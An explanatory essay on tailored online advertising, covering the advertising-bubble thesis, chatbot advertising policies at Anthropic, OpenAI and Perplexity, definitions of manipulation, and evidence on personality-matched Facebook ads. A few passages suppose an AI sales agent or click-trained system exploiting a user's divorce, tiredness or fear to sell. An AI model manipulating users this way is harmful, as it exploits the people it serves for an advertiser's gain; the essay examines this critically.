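Tim Hwang's book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) argues that online advertising is a bubble, like the mortgage market before the 2008 crash. Barrett (2022) summarises the argument in a review. Automated auctions turn people's attention into a standard product that software can trade on a vast scale, but buyers can't see what they are getting. Many people never look at the advertisements, and fraud is extensive. Advertising agencies and technology companies have little reason to expose these problems because they profit when spending grows. Hwang feared that a collapse would also hurt the publishers and users who depend on advertising to fund online content.

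Barrett found the evidence of waste and fraud compelling, but not the comparison with mortgages. The housing bubble burst because borrowers stopped repaying their banks, and Hwang does not identify an equivalent event in advertising. The overpricing may continue if everyone who could expose it gains from keeping quiet. TVRev's *Why Attention Is A Bubble That Won't Burst* (2026) adds that AI has changed the industry so much that Hwang's book already seems ancient.

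The crash that Hwang forecast has not happened so far. Meta's rising ad prices are evidence against that forecast, but much weaker evidence against the claim that advertisers overpay, because a price reflects what buyers believe an advertisement is worth, and they may be wrong.

The strongest answer to the measurement problem is that the largest platforms can now run experiments big enough to find small effects. Lewis and Rao predicted this in 2013, noting that only the biggest publishers could offer tests with tens of millions of people in each group, and that those publishers could use the lessons from large advertisers to advise small ones. A platform can also pool many advertisers in one test, as Meta did to detect the rise in clicks from its text-writing tool, which few of those advertisers could have detected alone.

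But a pooled result is an average, so a tool that helps the average advertiser may still lose money for a particular mattress company. The platform that runs the experiment also sells the advertising, so advertisers have reason to want an outside check.

### When rivals tailor too

Even if tailoring works and a company can prove it, competition may cancel the gain. In an invented example, two mattress companies each earn a profit of 100. A company that tailors its ads pays the platform 10 in fees and higher bids, and takes 20 of profit from a rival that does not tailor. If both companies tailor, neither takes profit from the other, and each earns 90 after paying the platform.

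| | B does not tailor | B tailors |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not tailor** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 80, B earns 110 |
| **A tailors** | A earns 110, B earns 80 | A earns 90, B earns 90 |

A earns 10 more by tailoring, whether B tailors (90 instead of 80) or not (110 instead of 100). B faces the same choice, so both tailor. Each then earns 10 less than if neither had, and the platform collects 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company can gain by stopping alone, because it would then earn 80 instead of 90.

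Even a well-run experiment could miss this problem. If A tests tailoring while B does nothing, A will correctly find that it gains 20 for a cost of 10. But the test doesn't measure how much of that gain comes from B or what will happen once B responds.

The outcome changes if tailoring brings in people who would not otherwise have bought from either company. Let $c$ be the cost of tailoring, $s$ the profit it takes from a rival that does not tailor, and $g$ the profit it brings in from new customers. A company will tailor whenever

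$$g + s > c,$$

but when both do it, they are better off only if $g > c$. With a cost of 10, new customers worth 15 would leave each company with 105. New customers worth 4 would leave each with 94, and they would still both tailor.

New demand is most likely where people don't know a product exists, or where a small maker of something unusual has trouble finding the few people who want it. Demand is harder to create for car insurance, which most drivers already have. Mattresses are in between, since an advertisement can persuade someone to replace an old one sooner. Profits can also rise without extra sales if more people buy a mattress that suits them and fewer return it.

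Advertising does not always hurt rivals. Shapiro and colleagues also estimated how a brand's sales responded to television advertising by its largest competitor. Of the brands with an estimate, about 10% clearly lost sales, about 10% clearly gained, and the rest showed no clear effect. A brand can gain when a competitor's advertisements bring new customers into the whole category. Companies may then advertise too little, because each would rather let the other pay.

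Tailored advertising could take more sales from rivals than television advertising does, because software can pick out people who are about to buy from a competitor. A television commercial reaches those people along with everyone else.

### Selling through a trusted assistant

Advertising through chatbots raises a different problem, because it can make users trust the chatbot less, which OpenAI's principles are meant to prevent. If Ana starts to suspect that a mattress company is paying for a chatbot's advice, she will give it less weight, and advertisers will have weakened the influence they were paying for.

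*Claude is a space to think*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, rules out advertising in Claude, including sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users did not ask for. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled advertisements reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer, and that limits on advertising tend to loosen once a company depends on the revenue. It accepts that opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems, and promises to explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the decision.

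Refusing to carry advertisements costs Anthropic little. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, all from subscriptions and charges for using its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Even if Claude could match ChatGPT's pre-holiday advertising revenue of about $2 billion a year, that would add only about 4% to Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter rate. Having no advertisements also helps to sell subscriptions. The policy was still in place in November, but Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* (2026) suggested that a stock market listing and heavy financial commitments could test it. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing.

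Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions by searching the web, is a more informative case because it has tried advertising. It introduced sponsored questions in late 2024 and later phased them out. Its executives told the Financial Times in February 2026 that advertisements could make users doubt everything else they read. Perplexity also had commercial reasons for dropping them, since it relied mainly on subscriptions and its advertising business was small.

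OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial "clearly dishonest" on X because it showed a chatbot working advertisements into personal advice, which OpenAI had promised not to do. He also said that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to serve the many who can't pay for a subscription. OpenAI still limits advertisements to the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT, which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined in October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

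OpenAI currently has more to lose than to gain. A $2 billion advertising business would be about 6% of the total revenue it expects this year. If distrust reduced its other revenue by about the same amount, the advertising would add nothing. OpenAI reported no loss of trust in the first weeks of the test. The people who see advertisements also pay it little or nothing, so annoying them costs it less in the short run. But some of them would have become subscribers, and an advertisement could push them to upgrade or send them to a rival.

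Google has sold ads beside search results for more than two decades and people still use it, which is encouraging for OpenAI. Anthropic answers that people expect to sort paid results from unpaid ones on a search page, and that they reveal more about themselves in a conversation. Google's experience is a reasonable guide to labelled ads under ChatGPT's answers, but a much weaker guide to a sales agent that brings up Ana's divorce while recommending a mattress.

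## Whether tailored advertising serves people or manipulates them

An AI sales agent that mentions Ana's divorce while recommending a mattress might be helping her. She is sleeping badly and furnishing a bedroom on her own, and a pitch written for couples would waste her time. But the agent might also have learned that people in her position ask fewer questions about the price. Defenders and critics of tailored advertising could agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it wronged her.

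### The case that it serves people

Suppose a small workshop sells shoes in pairs of two different sizes, for people whose feet don't match. A newspaper advertisement would cost more than it earned, because almost no readers need the shoes. Targeting lets the workshop reach the few who do, and tailoring lets it tell a runner about grip and a waiter about comfort when standing all day. Buyers get shoes they wanted but didn't know existed, and everyone else is spared the advertisement. Professor Elea Feit, quoted in Washington University Law Review (2021), similarly says that marketing emails annoy fewer people when companies send them only to those likely to care.

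Defenders can argue that emotional tailoring also serves people, because feelings are part of a person's situation. A funeral director who spoke to a widow as if she were hunting for a bargain would not be showing her more respect. Most people would call a shop assistant considerate for noticing a customer's worry and addressing it.

Some evidence suggests that online advertising helps small sellers and their customers. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that American markets became more concentrated and prices rose when digital advertising became less effective. It also cites a study suggesting that digital advertising helped craft breweries expand.

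Advertising also pays for services that people value highly. In a 2022 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median American user wanted $49 to give up Facebook for a month, while Facebook earned about $16 a month from each user in the United States and Canada. Advertising also gives people who could not afford a subscription the same service as everyone else.

That last argument is a better defence of advertising in general than of tailoring. A website can sell advertisements that match the topic of the page without knowing anything about the reader, although it would probably earn less. To justify tailoring, defenders need to show that the extra revenue matters to the service and that users get some of the benefit.

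### Three economic views of advertising

Economists have argued for a century over why people respond to advertising. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) sorts their answers into three views. On the informative view, people learn from advertisements what exists, where to find it and what it costs, which makes it easier to compare sellers. On the persuasive view, advertisements change people's tastes and make similar products seem more different than they are. On the complementary view, advertisements add to people's enjoyment of the product.

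Whether advertising informs or persuades affects the price. In the Dorfman–Steiner example, the most profitable price for a mattress was $800 when a 1% price rise lost the company 4% of its sales. If informative advertising made buyers compare more carefully, so that a 1% rise lost 5% of sales, the most profitable price would fall to $750. If persuasive advertising attached buyers to the brand, so that the same rise lost only 3%, it would go up to $900. Bagwell concludes from decades of evidence that no single view of advertising is right for every market.

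Even an advertisement without facts can be useful to the person who sees it. Bagwell credits the economist Phillip Nelson with the idea that companies have reason to advertise to the people who will value a product most. If so, Ana can take seeing a mattress advertisement as a hint that the mattress would suit her. Tailoring could make this hint much more reliable, but only if the software targets people who will be glad they bought, rather than everyone likely to buy, some of whom may regret it.

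The complementary view is the most favourable to emotional advertising. Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat an advertisement as something people consume, much as they consume the product. Bagwell writes a person's wellbeing in this theory as

$$U = U(A, X, Y),$$

where $A$ is the amount of advertising for a product, $X$ the amount of the product and $Y$ everything else. Becker and Murphy assume that more advertising makes an extra unit of the product worth more to the buyer:

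$$\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial A\,\partial X} > 0.$$

Murphy compares an advertisement and its product to films and popcorn, each of which makes the other more appealing. A runner may enjoy shoes more because an advertisement linked them with a great athlete. Similarly, an advertisement that presented a new mattress as a fresh start could give Ana something the foam alone would not.

Under the theory, an advertisement can raise demand for a product even if the advertisement itself makes people worse off ($\partial U/\partial A < 0$). According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker and Murphy accept that many advertisements cause anxiety, envy or guilt and still sell. Becker even thought it easier to explain consumers' behaviour by assuming that many advertisements make people feel worse.

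Becker and Murphy call an advertisement a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if they would have to be paid. The economist John Quiggin accepted this test in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (2006) and argued that most advertisements fail it, since television companies have to supply programmes to get anyone to watch the advertisements. He added that an advertisement can raise demand by making people unhappy with what they already own. ChatGPT's free users can avoid advertisements by accepting fewer messages, which is a version of the test. The share who do so would give a rough idea of how much people dislike advertisements.

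### Facebook with and without advertisements

Facebook has run something close to this test since 2013. It randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to a group that never sees advertisements in the newsfeed, the main list of posts. In 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some from that group and some who saw advertisements as usual.

The researchers offered each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month, which the person could accept or refuse. They said the offer would be real for a random selection of those who accepted, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers paid the 113 people who then stayed off Facebook for the month. They used all the answers to estimate the offer that half of each group would refuse.

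The median value of Facebook was $31.95 a month for people without advertisements and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be chance. The data are compatible with advertisements lowering the median value by as much as $3.06 a month or raising it by as much as $1.25. A loss of $3.06 would be small compared with $31, though it is about what Facebook earned each month from the average user worldwide. People who saw advertisements also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, possibly because the advertisements sent them to other sites or displaced more absorbing posts.

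This is good evidence that ordinary Facebook advertisements are not a serious nuisance to the typical user. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta and another had worked there during the research, but the random assignment and large sample make the result hard to dismiss.

The experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is much weaker evidence about tailoring than about advertising as a whole, because it compared the usual targeted advertisements with none and, as they point out, did not vary the data behind them. An experiment on tailoring would need another group that saw the same number of advertisements, chosen or written without personal data. People's pleasure at relevant advertisements may have roughly cancelled out their annoyance at intrusive ones.

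The survey also measured how much people valued Facebook, not what they bought because of it. Ana could waste $800 on a mattress and value Facebook as much as before, especially if she never connected the two. A median can also hide severe harm to a small minority. The survey took place in 2022, before advertisers could cheaply tailor text to thousands of readers.

### Does competition reward manipulation?

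Critics start by observing that people make predictable mistakes. In one study, 97% of consumers thought they were average or better at avoiding accidents with bicycles or power mowers. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999), the legal scholars Hanson and Kysar argued that markets turn such mistakes into profit. A company that sells mowers controls the pictures, the wording and the order in which buyers learn things. It gains when buyers underestimate the danger, because they will pay more. If its rivals exploit this and it does not, it loses business. Hanson and Kysar therefore called manipulation an "inevitable result of the competitive market". Companies don't have to plan it, because they can keep whatever sells without knowing why it works.

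People's mistakes may be predictable in a laboratory but much less so in a shop, where several biases can push a buyer in opposite directions. Hanson and Kysar agree that researchers often can't predict which bias will have the strongest effect, but they argue that sellers don't need to, because sellers can find out by trial and error.

Sellers also control only part of the setting. Ana can read reviews, ask a friend or send the mattress back. Hanson and Kysar describe a car advertisement in which a driver calmly escapes an avalanche and a herd of elk. It appeals to viewers' belief that skill will protect them, but Hanson and Kysar admit that they cannot remember which company made the car.

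Sellers also don't profit from every mistake a buyer makes. A seller who misleads someone about a product they buy every week may lose years of their custom, so the argument is stronger for loans and cigarettes than for bread. In a companion article, Hanson and Kysar draw their main evidence from the cigarette industry.

The claim about competition is the most doubtful, at least for individual advertisers. Competition can weed out less profitable advertisements only if companies can tell which ones they are. Lewis and Rao found that even large companies often can't. Platforms can run far larger tests, so they could quickly discover an exploitative message by accident. They could discover a helpful one the same way, and they couldn't tell from a click which kind it was.

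### When the seller knows one person's weaknesses

Prices that end in 99 cents work on shoppers in general. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argued that companies would learn to exploit the weaknesses of each person separately. His argument has four premises:

1. People increasingly deal with companies through devices that record what they do, that companies design, and that can reach them at any hour.
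2. Software can use those records to find out when and how a particular person makes bad decisions.
3. Companies can adjust the timing and wording of an offer to take advantage.
4. What is profitable for the company is sometimes bad for the customer.

The devices that give companies this access also help customers. Calo acknowledges that a shopper with a phone can compare prices in seconds and that a record of every transaction can make fraud easier to detect.

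Finding a person's weaknesses is hard. To recognise a bad decision, software would need a standard for what a good one looks like for that person, and Calo concedes that this is probably infeasible. He suggests that companies could instead look for moments when people behave unusually and the company benefits, without needing to explain why. If people happened to pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, a jeweller could wait for the next power cut. But unusual purchases are often sensible. Ana buys a mattress about once a decade, so any mattress she buys will look unusual for her.

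Calo describes research on adjusting an offer to a person's "persuasion profile". The same toothpaste is described as a "best selling" brand to people who follow the crowd and as available "while supplies last" to people who fear missing out. His argument depends on such changes having a substantial effect, but tests of messages matched to their recipients have often found small effects.

Some of the early examples were also weaker than they looked. In 2013 the marketing firm PHD claimed that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended selling beauty products at such "prime vulnerability moments". This shows that a marketer was willing to try the tactic, but not that it worked. Calo also imagined a doughnut shop texting a dieter whose willpower had run low. The example drew on research suggesting that people use up their willpower, but a replication in 23 laboratories, led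 by Martin Hagger and published in 2016, found almost no such effect.

Companies' interests conflict with those of consumers in some cases but not all, because companies also make money by pleasing people. Calo wants the law to intervene only where the two sides' interests clearly diverge. He compares the problem to that of an estate agent who helps a buyer, knows how much the buyer can afford, and earns more if the price is higher.

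Some sceptics reply that salespeople have always read their customers. Calo answers that a salesperson can read only a few people at a time and mass advertising treats millions largely alike, whereas software can read millions of people individually. In a published response, Vladeck agreed with most of this but thought that other developments might reduce the danger. Tseng's *Making Vulnerability* (2025) examines platforms' power to make people vulnerable in the first place. A shopping app that keeps Ana scrolling until two in the morning has helped create the tiredness that an advertiser could then exploit.

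### Zuboff's critique of surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, objects to the whole business model behind tailored advertising. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that technology companies collect far more data about behaviour than they need to improve their services, and take it without meaningful permission. They use this surplus to make predictions, which they sell to advertisers. Companies also have a reason to steer people's behaviour, because doing so makes the predictions more accurate. She concludes that people are losing the ability to decide their own future.

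The FTC found that the companies it examined held data even on people who had never signed up for their services. Defenders can argue that users get a valuable service in return, and that no clear line separates data that improves a service from data that sells advertisements, but this defence doesn't work for non-users.

Zuboff's claim that platforms sell predictions is roughly right, although advertisers buy showings, clicks or sales and usually never see the prediction behind them.

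The claim that companies steer people is much harder to support. Companies have an incentive to do so, but the measured effects are modest. Even the 3% rise in conversions from Meta's newer ranking model could come from showing people things they already wanted. Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist, argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies say about their power to persuade, and that their monopolies are the greater danger.

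The conclusion about people's futures depends on how strong the steering is. An advertisement that sways one person in 10,000 can be very profitable when a billion people see it, even though almost all of them are free to ignore it. *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice* (Martin, 2022) argues that companies threaten people's autonomy merely by being in a position to manipulate them, so critics don't need to prove a large effect. Taken alone, that argument would also count against doctors and spouses, who know our weaknesses better than any advertiser. But we expect doctors and spouses to be on our side, so the case against advertisers still depends on Calo's concern about conflicting interests.

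### Three definitions and four cases

Calling an advertisement manipulative usually means more than that it is persuasive or emotional. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what the extra ingredient is:

- Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.
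- Robert Noggle, a philosopher, argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that people manipulate when they try to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of their own standards for what that person should believe, want or feel. Trying to frighten someone more than you think the danger deserves is an example.
- Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, proposed in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) that an attempt to influence a choice is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. This makes manipulation a matter of degree.

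These definitions are easier to compare on specific cases:

- **A sleep remedy.** Ana tells a chatbot that she hasn't slept properly for a week. A labelled advertisement under the answer offers a remedy and gives its price and an accurate account of the evidence.
- **A loan.** Software infers from a man's frantic searches at midnight that he is panicking about his rent. It shows him an expensive loan with a one-tap button. He doesn't know why it appeared, and the lender believes he would decide better in the morning.
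- **A charity appeal.** A hospice writes to a woman on the anniversary of her mother's death there. It says why it is writing now and what a gift would pay for.
- **An anti-smoking message.** A health agency secretly infers that a smoker is afraid of leaving his children without a father. It shows him a film of a wedding with an empty chair. The agency believes that he underestimates the danger.

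Applying the definitions gives these results:

| Is it manipulation? | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep remedy | No | No | No |
| Loan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charity appeal | No | No | Slightly, if at all |
| Anti-smoking message | Probably | No | To some extent |

Small changes can reverse these answers. Suppose the seller shows the sleep advertisement at three in the morning because it knows from its records that exhausted people don't check the price. If Ana doesn't know this, the advertisement becomes manipulative under all three definitions. She couldn't detect the difference by reading it more carefully, because the wording is the same.

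Suppose the loan advertisement adds, "You are seeing this because you seem worried about money." The influence is no longer covert, so Susser and colleagues' definition may no longer apply. But a man in a panic may press the button anyway. Sunstein's definition fits this case better, because the offer still gives him little chance to reflect. Showing him the full cost and letting him cancel the next day would help him much more than the explanation.

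Unlike panic, grief need not make someone's judgement worse. The daughter might still choose to give money to the hospice after a month's thought. The appeal would become manipulative on Noggle's definition if the fundraiser believed she had nothing to feel guilty about but hinted that she had let her mother down.

The smoker is the hardest case. Noggle would accept making him more afraid if the agency sincerely thinks he isn't afraid enough. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, secretly using his fear is still manipulation, even for a good purpose. Posner (2016), in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, would judge government manipulation for the public good by its effect on people's welfare, so he could accept the film if it saved enough lives.

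Defenders and critics of tailored advertising also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. If it is wrong because it leaves people worse off, a company can defend itself by showing that its customers are better off. But if the wrong lies in preventing people from making their own decisions, even a customer who is delighted with the purchase may have been wronged. An ad for an emergency loan would still be manipulative even if the loan saved the man from eviction.

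Software creates a further difficulty for Noggle's definition, which depends on what the manipulator thinks people should feel. A system trained to win clicks may learn to frighten people even if nobody at the company intended it. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers an alternative in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021), which treats carelessness as essential to manipulation. This fits such a system well, because a company that selects messages only by clicks could be blamed for never checking whether they help people decide.

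### How long a false appeal lasts

A platform can use the same data to serve people or exploit them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when each happens.

In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products. The user doesn't know how good the products are and learns slowly from experience. Some are "glossy", meaning they seem better than they are for a while, perhaps because of attractive packaging. Before AI, the platform can't identify glossy products any better than the user can. With AI, it learns from similar users which products are glossy, while the user still can't tell.

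A platform that knows which products will disappoint a user, and how soon, can steer the user away from them or towards bad ones that will take a long time to disappoint. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that AI benefits users when bad products quickly lose their initial appeal and harms them when that appeal lasts.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Ana can buy one of two sleep remedies, each for $20 a month. The good one is worth $25 a month to her, so she gains $5. The glossy one is worth $16, so she loses $4, but at first she can't tell them apart. The platform earns a commission of $3 a month on the good remedy and $8 on the glossy one. Ana keeps buying the good remedy all year, but she stops buying the glossy one and leaves the platform as soon as she realises it's worth less than she pays. Without data, the platform picks a remedy at random.

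| Over one year | Gloss lasts 2 months | Gloss lasts 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Platform earns from the good remedy | $36 | $36 |
| Platform earns from the glossy remedy | $16 | $80 |
| Ana's average result without data | gains $26 | gains $10 |
| Ana's result with data | gains $60 | loses $40 |

If the gloss lasts two months, the platform earns most by recommending the good remedy, and its data more than doubles Ana's gain. If it lasts ten months, the platform earns most by recommending the bad remedy, and the data turns her gain into a loss. The data raises the platform's earnings in both cases, so higher profits do not show whether customers are better off.

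Acemoglu and colleagues find that a platform with a larger range of products can manipulate consumers more intensively, because it has more glossy, low-quality products to offer. Ali Makhdoumi, one of the four economists, says in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that platforms can also predict what drives impulse buying and may use it for gain.

We can't learn from the model how long false appeal lasts in real markets, but we can use it to decide where to look. Ana will know within weeks whether a mattress hurts her back, and she may be able to return it. She might take a supplement for years without knowing whether it works, and she may not understand the true cost of a loan until she has nearly repaid it. Data about her is more likely to work against her when she is choosing the supplement or the loan.

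Acemoglu and colleagues study which product a platform offers, not how it words the offer. But tailored wording could prolong the time a product seems better than it is. When one appeal stops working on a buyer, a system that writes new messages at almost no cost can try another, and the buyer may take longer to notice that the product has not improved.

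## Whether matching a message to a person makes it more persuasive

Investors who expect tailored advertising to make money and critics who expect it to do harm both assume that a message is more persuasive when it fits the reader. Psychologists have tested this for decades and have often found that matched messages are more persuasive, though the size of the advantage depends a great deal on what they compared those messages with.

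Suppose a company wants to sell Ana a mattress. Software may write a better advertisement than a copywriter would. A version for introverts may persuade her more than a good general one, and a version for somebody who has had a dreadful week may work better still. People often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. If AI writes better advertisements for everyone, that is a reason to use it for copywriting, but not to collect data about Ana's personality.

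Many experiments also compare a matched message with a mismatched one, such as a party-themed advertisement shown to a shy person. A company can instead show everybody its best general advertisement, so tailoring is worth paying for only if it works better than that.

### Three campaigns on Facebook

The best-known evidence comes from three advertising campaigns that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran, which reached about 3.7 million people (*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, 2017).

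Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used Likes (the pages and topics people had endorsed on Facebook) as a proxy. They had a database of millions of users' Likes and their scores on a 100-question personality test. Liking "Stargate" tended to go with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. The researchers picked ten Likes for each end of the scale and aimed advertisements at people who had one of them. A single Like is a crude guide to personality, and Matz and colleagues argue that a fuller profile would have produced larger effects.

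One campaign, for a British beauty retailer, targeted only women. The researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both groups for a week. It led to 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. Purchases rose from about 1.0 to about 1.5 per 10,000 women reached, or one extra purchase for every 19,000 women.

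Splitting the purchases by audience makes the result look weaker. These are purchases per 10,000 women, calculated from the published counts:

| Audience | Advertisement for introverts | Advertisement for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 1.59 | 0.81 |
| Extraverts | 1.14 | 1.44 |

If the two audiences are equally large, matching produces an average of 1.51 purchases per 10,000, and showing everybody the advertisement for introverts would produce 1.36. The gain from matching is therefore 11% over the better of the two advertisements, instead of 54%. That 11% comes entirely from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the advertisement for extraverts and 90 after seeing the one for introverts, from audiences of similar size. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

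The second campaign promoted a crossword app and used a different trait, openness to experience, roughly a preference for novelty over convention. It reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installations. Matched advertisements again did better overall, by a factor of 1.31. But the advertisement written for conventional people did at least as well as the other in both audiences, so the developer could have shown it to everyone without targeting by personality. Conventional people installed the app at a rate of 0.96% when they saw the conventional advertisement and 0.41% when they saw the alternative. For people high in openness, the rates were 0.54% with the conventional advertisement and 0.48% with the alternative, a difference that could easily be chance.

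The third campaign is closest to the choice a real company faces. A games company's existing audience for its bubble-shooting puzzle was people who liked similar games, and their Likes suggested that they were unusually introverted. The company's standard advertisement promised intense action. The researchers tried a gentler one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of people reached. The gentler advertisement might have been better for everyone, but Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this was not the only reason for the increase.

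Across the beauty campaign, matching made no difference to clicks. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal* points out that the highest click-through rate was for an advertisement designed for extraverts, among introverts. The entire effect came after the click, with about 4.6 of every 100 clicks leading to a purchase when the advertisement matched and 3.0 when it did not. Perhaps a matched message puts people in the mood to buy without making them more likely to click, or perhaps the two advertisements brought different women to the shop.

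### The dispute over who saw the advertisements

In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018), Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson argued that the people who saw the matched advertisement may have differed from those who saw the mismatched one in ways unrelated to the message, because Facebook uses its own predictions to decide who within an audience sees each advertisement. Researchers call this *divergent delivery*.

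A platform's choice of who sees each advertisement can create an apparent matching effect where none exists. In an invented example, a mattress company tests a calm advertisement and a lively one on introverts. Among those already shopping for a mattress, 4 in 10,000 will buy one regardless of which advertisement they see. Among the rest, 1 in 10,000 will. The shoppers click on the calm advertisement more often, so the platform shows it to them more. The calm advertisement then has the higher purchase rate among introverts, even though neither advertisement was more persuasive.

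| | Shown to shoppers | Shown to others | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm advertisement | 600,000 | 400,000 | 240 + 40 = 280 |
| Lively advertisement | 300,000 | 700,000 | 120 + 70 = 190 |

The calm advertisement appears to sell 47% more to introverts, though neither advertisement changed anybody's mind. If the platform did the reverse among extraverts, the company would see a false matching effect. The error can also hide which advertisement is better. If the lively wording really made everyone 20% more likely to buy, it would sell 228 mattresses, still fewer than the calm one.

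In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agreed that Facebook's algorithms could threaten field studies in general but thought them highly unlikely to explain these results. Their case is reasonable, because to produce the pattern in the beauty campaign, the algorithm would have had to find better customers for the matched advertisement in both audiences. That is less likely than one advertisement happening to reach better customers. The purchase results also held up when the researchers allowed for age.

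That doesn't resolve the question, because the algorithm is designed to find the people most receptive to each advertisement, and it has far more data about them than their age. The original experiments are therefore decent evidence that the matched campaigns sold more, but much weaker evidence that the wording was the reason.

### How common the problem is

Later research has made the objection look stronger. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment that helped the city of Detroit advertise public jobs on Facebook and Instagram. The platform randomly made each person eligible for one of 14 advertisements, then chose which eligible people would see it. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw advertisements for work in a domestic violence unit and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for patrol officers. They also made up a slightly larger share of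 the audience for emotional wording (50.3%) than for rational wording (49.2%). Anyone who tests an emotional message against a factual one on such a platform may therefore be comparing different kinds of people.

A gap of one percentage point in gender would hardly matter by itself, and an analyst could correct for it. Braun and Schwartz worry more about characteristics that the platform uses but the advertiser never sees. Two groups with the same share of women may still differ in how interested they are in mattresses.

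Gordon, one of the three critics, later helped to measure the problem inside Meta. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared two or more campaigns. They had access to the 72 numbers that summarise each user for Meta's advertising system, along with age, gender and similar facts. In 22% of their comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a concerning difference. Tests in which Meta withheld a campaign from a random group had almost no such imbalances.

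Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving every advertisement in a test the same goal, budget, bidding method and placement. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in tests that met all their conditions. But only three of the 181,890 tests met them, and a search through two years of records found 17 more.

It is also possible to measure the algorithm's contribution directly, as Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, did with a third version of an advertisement. One group could see an ordinary advertisement, and another could see the same advertisement with a line of text aimed at women. For the third group, the researchers gave Meta's algorithm the information about the women's version but left the visible advertisement unchanged. Any difference between this group and the ordinary one must come from the algorithm. The share of showings that went to women changed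 as follows, in percentage points:

$$\underbrace{+2.07}_{\text{algorithm}} \;+\; \underbrace{(-0.68)}_{\text{visible text}} \;=\; +1.39$$

The algorithm therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the change, and the text that people could read had a slight effect in the opposite direction. This was a single week-long campaign, and it measured who saw the advertisement, not who was persuaded. Still, a researcher running an ordinary test would have seen only the total of 1.39 and might have attributed all of it to the wording.

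Some advertisers don't need to separate the effect of an ad's words from the effect of the audience Meta chose for it. A mattress company that plans to keep advertising on Meta mainly wants to know which campaign brings in more orders, and Meta will go on choosing the audience after the test ends. Burtch and colleagues defend the test design on these grounds. The distinction matters if the company wants to reuse the winning words in an email, or if a regulator wants to know whether the words themselves influence people.

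### Matched messages in other experiments

Researchers can avoid divergent delivery by assigning messages themselves, usually in a survey or a laboratory. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (2022), a meta-analysis by Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, combined the results of 702 such tests of messages matched to people's motives, including their goals and values. Matched messages were more persuasive on average, but the advantage was modest and varied widely between experiments.

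With that many tests, it is hard to doubt that matching sometimes works. The average is less useful to a company deciding whether to buy tailoring software, because when a test compares matched and mismatched messages, part of the apparent benefit may come from the mismatched message putting people off. The extraverts' advertisement seems to have done this with introverts in the beauty campaign.

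Matching can also work outside a laboratory. Shumanov, Cooper and Ewing (2021), in *Using AI predicted personality to enhance advertising effectiveness*, used software to infer the personalities of 35,264 bank customers from their language. They found that matching advertisements to the customers' dominant trait could make them more persuasive for most personality types.

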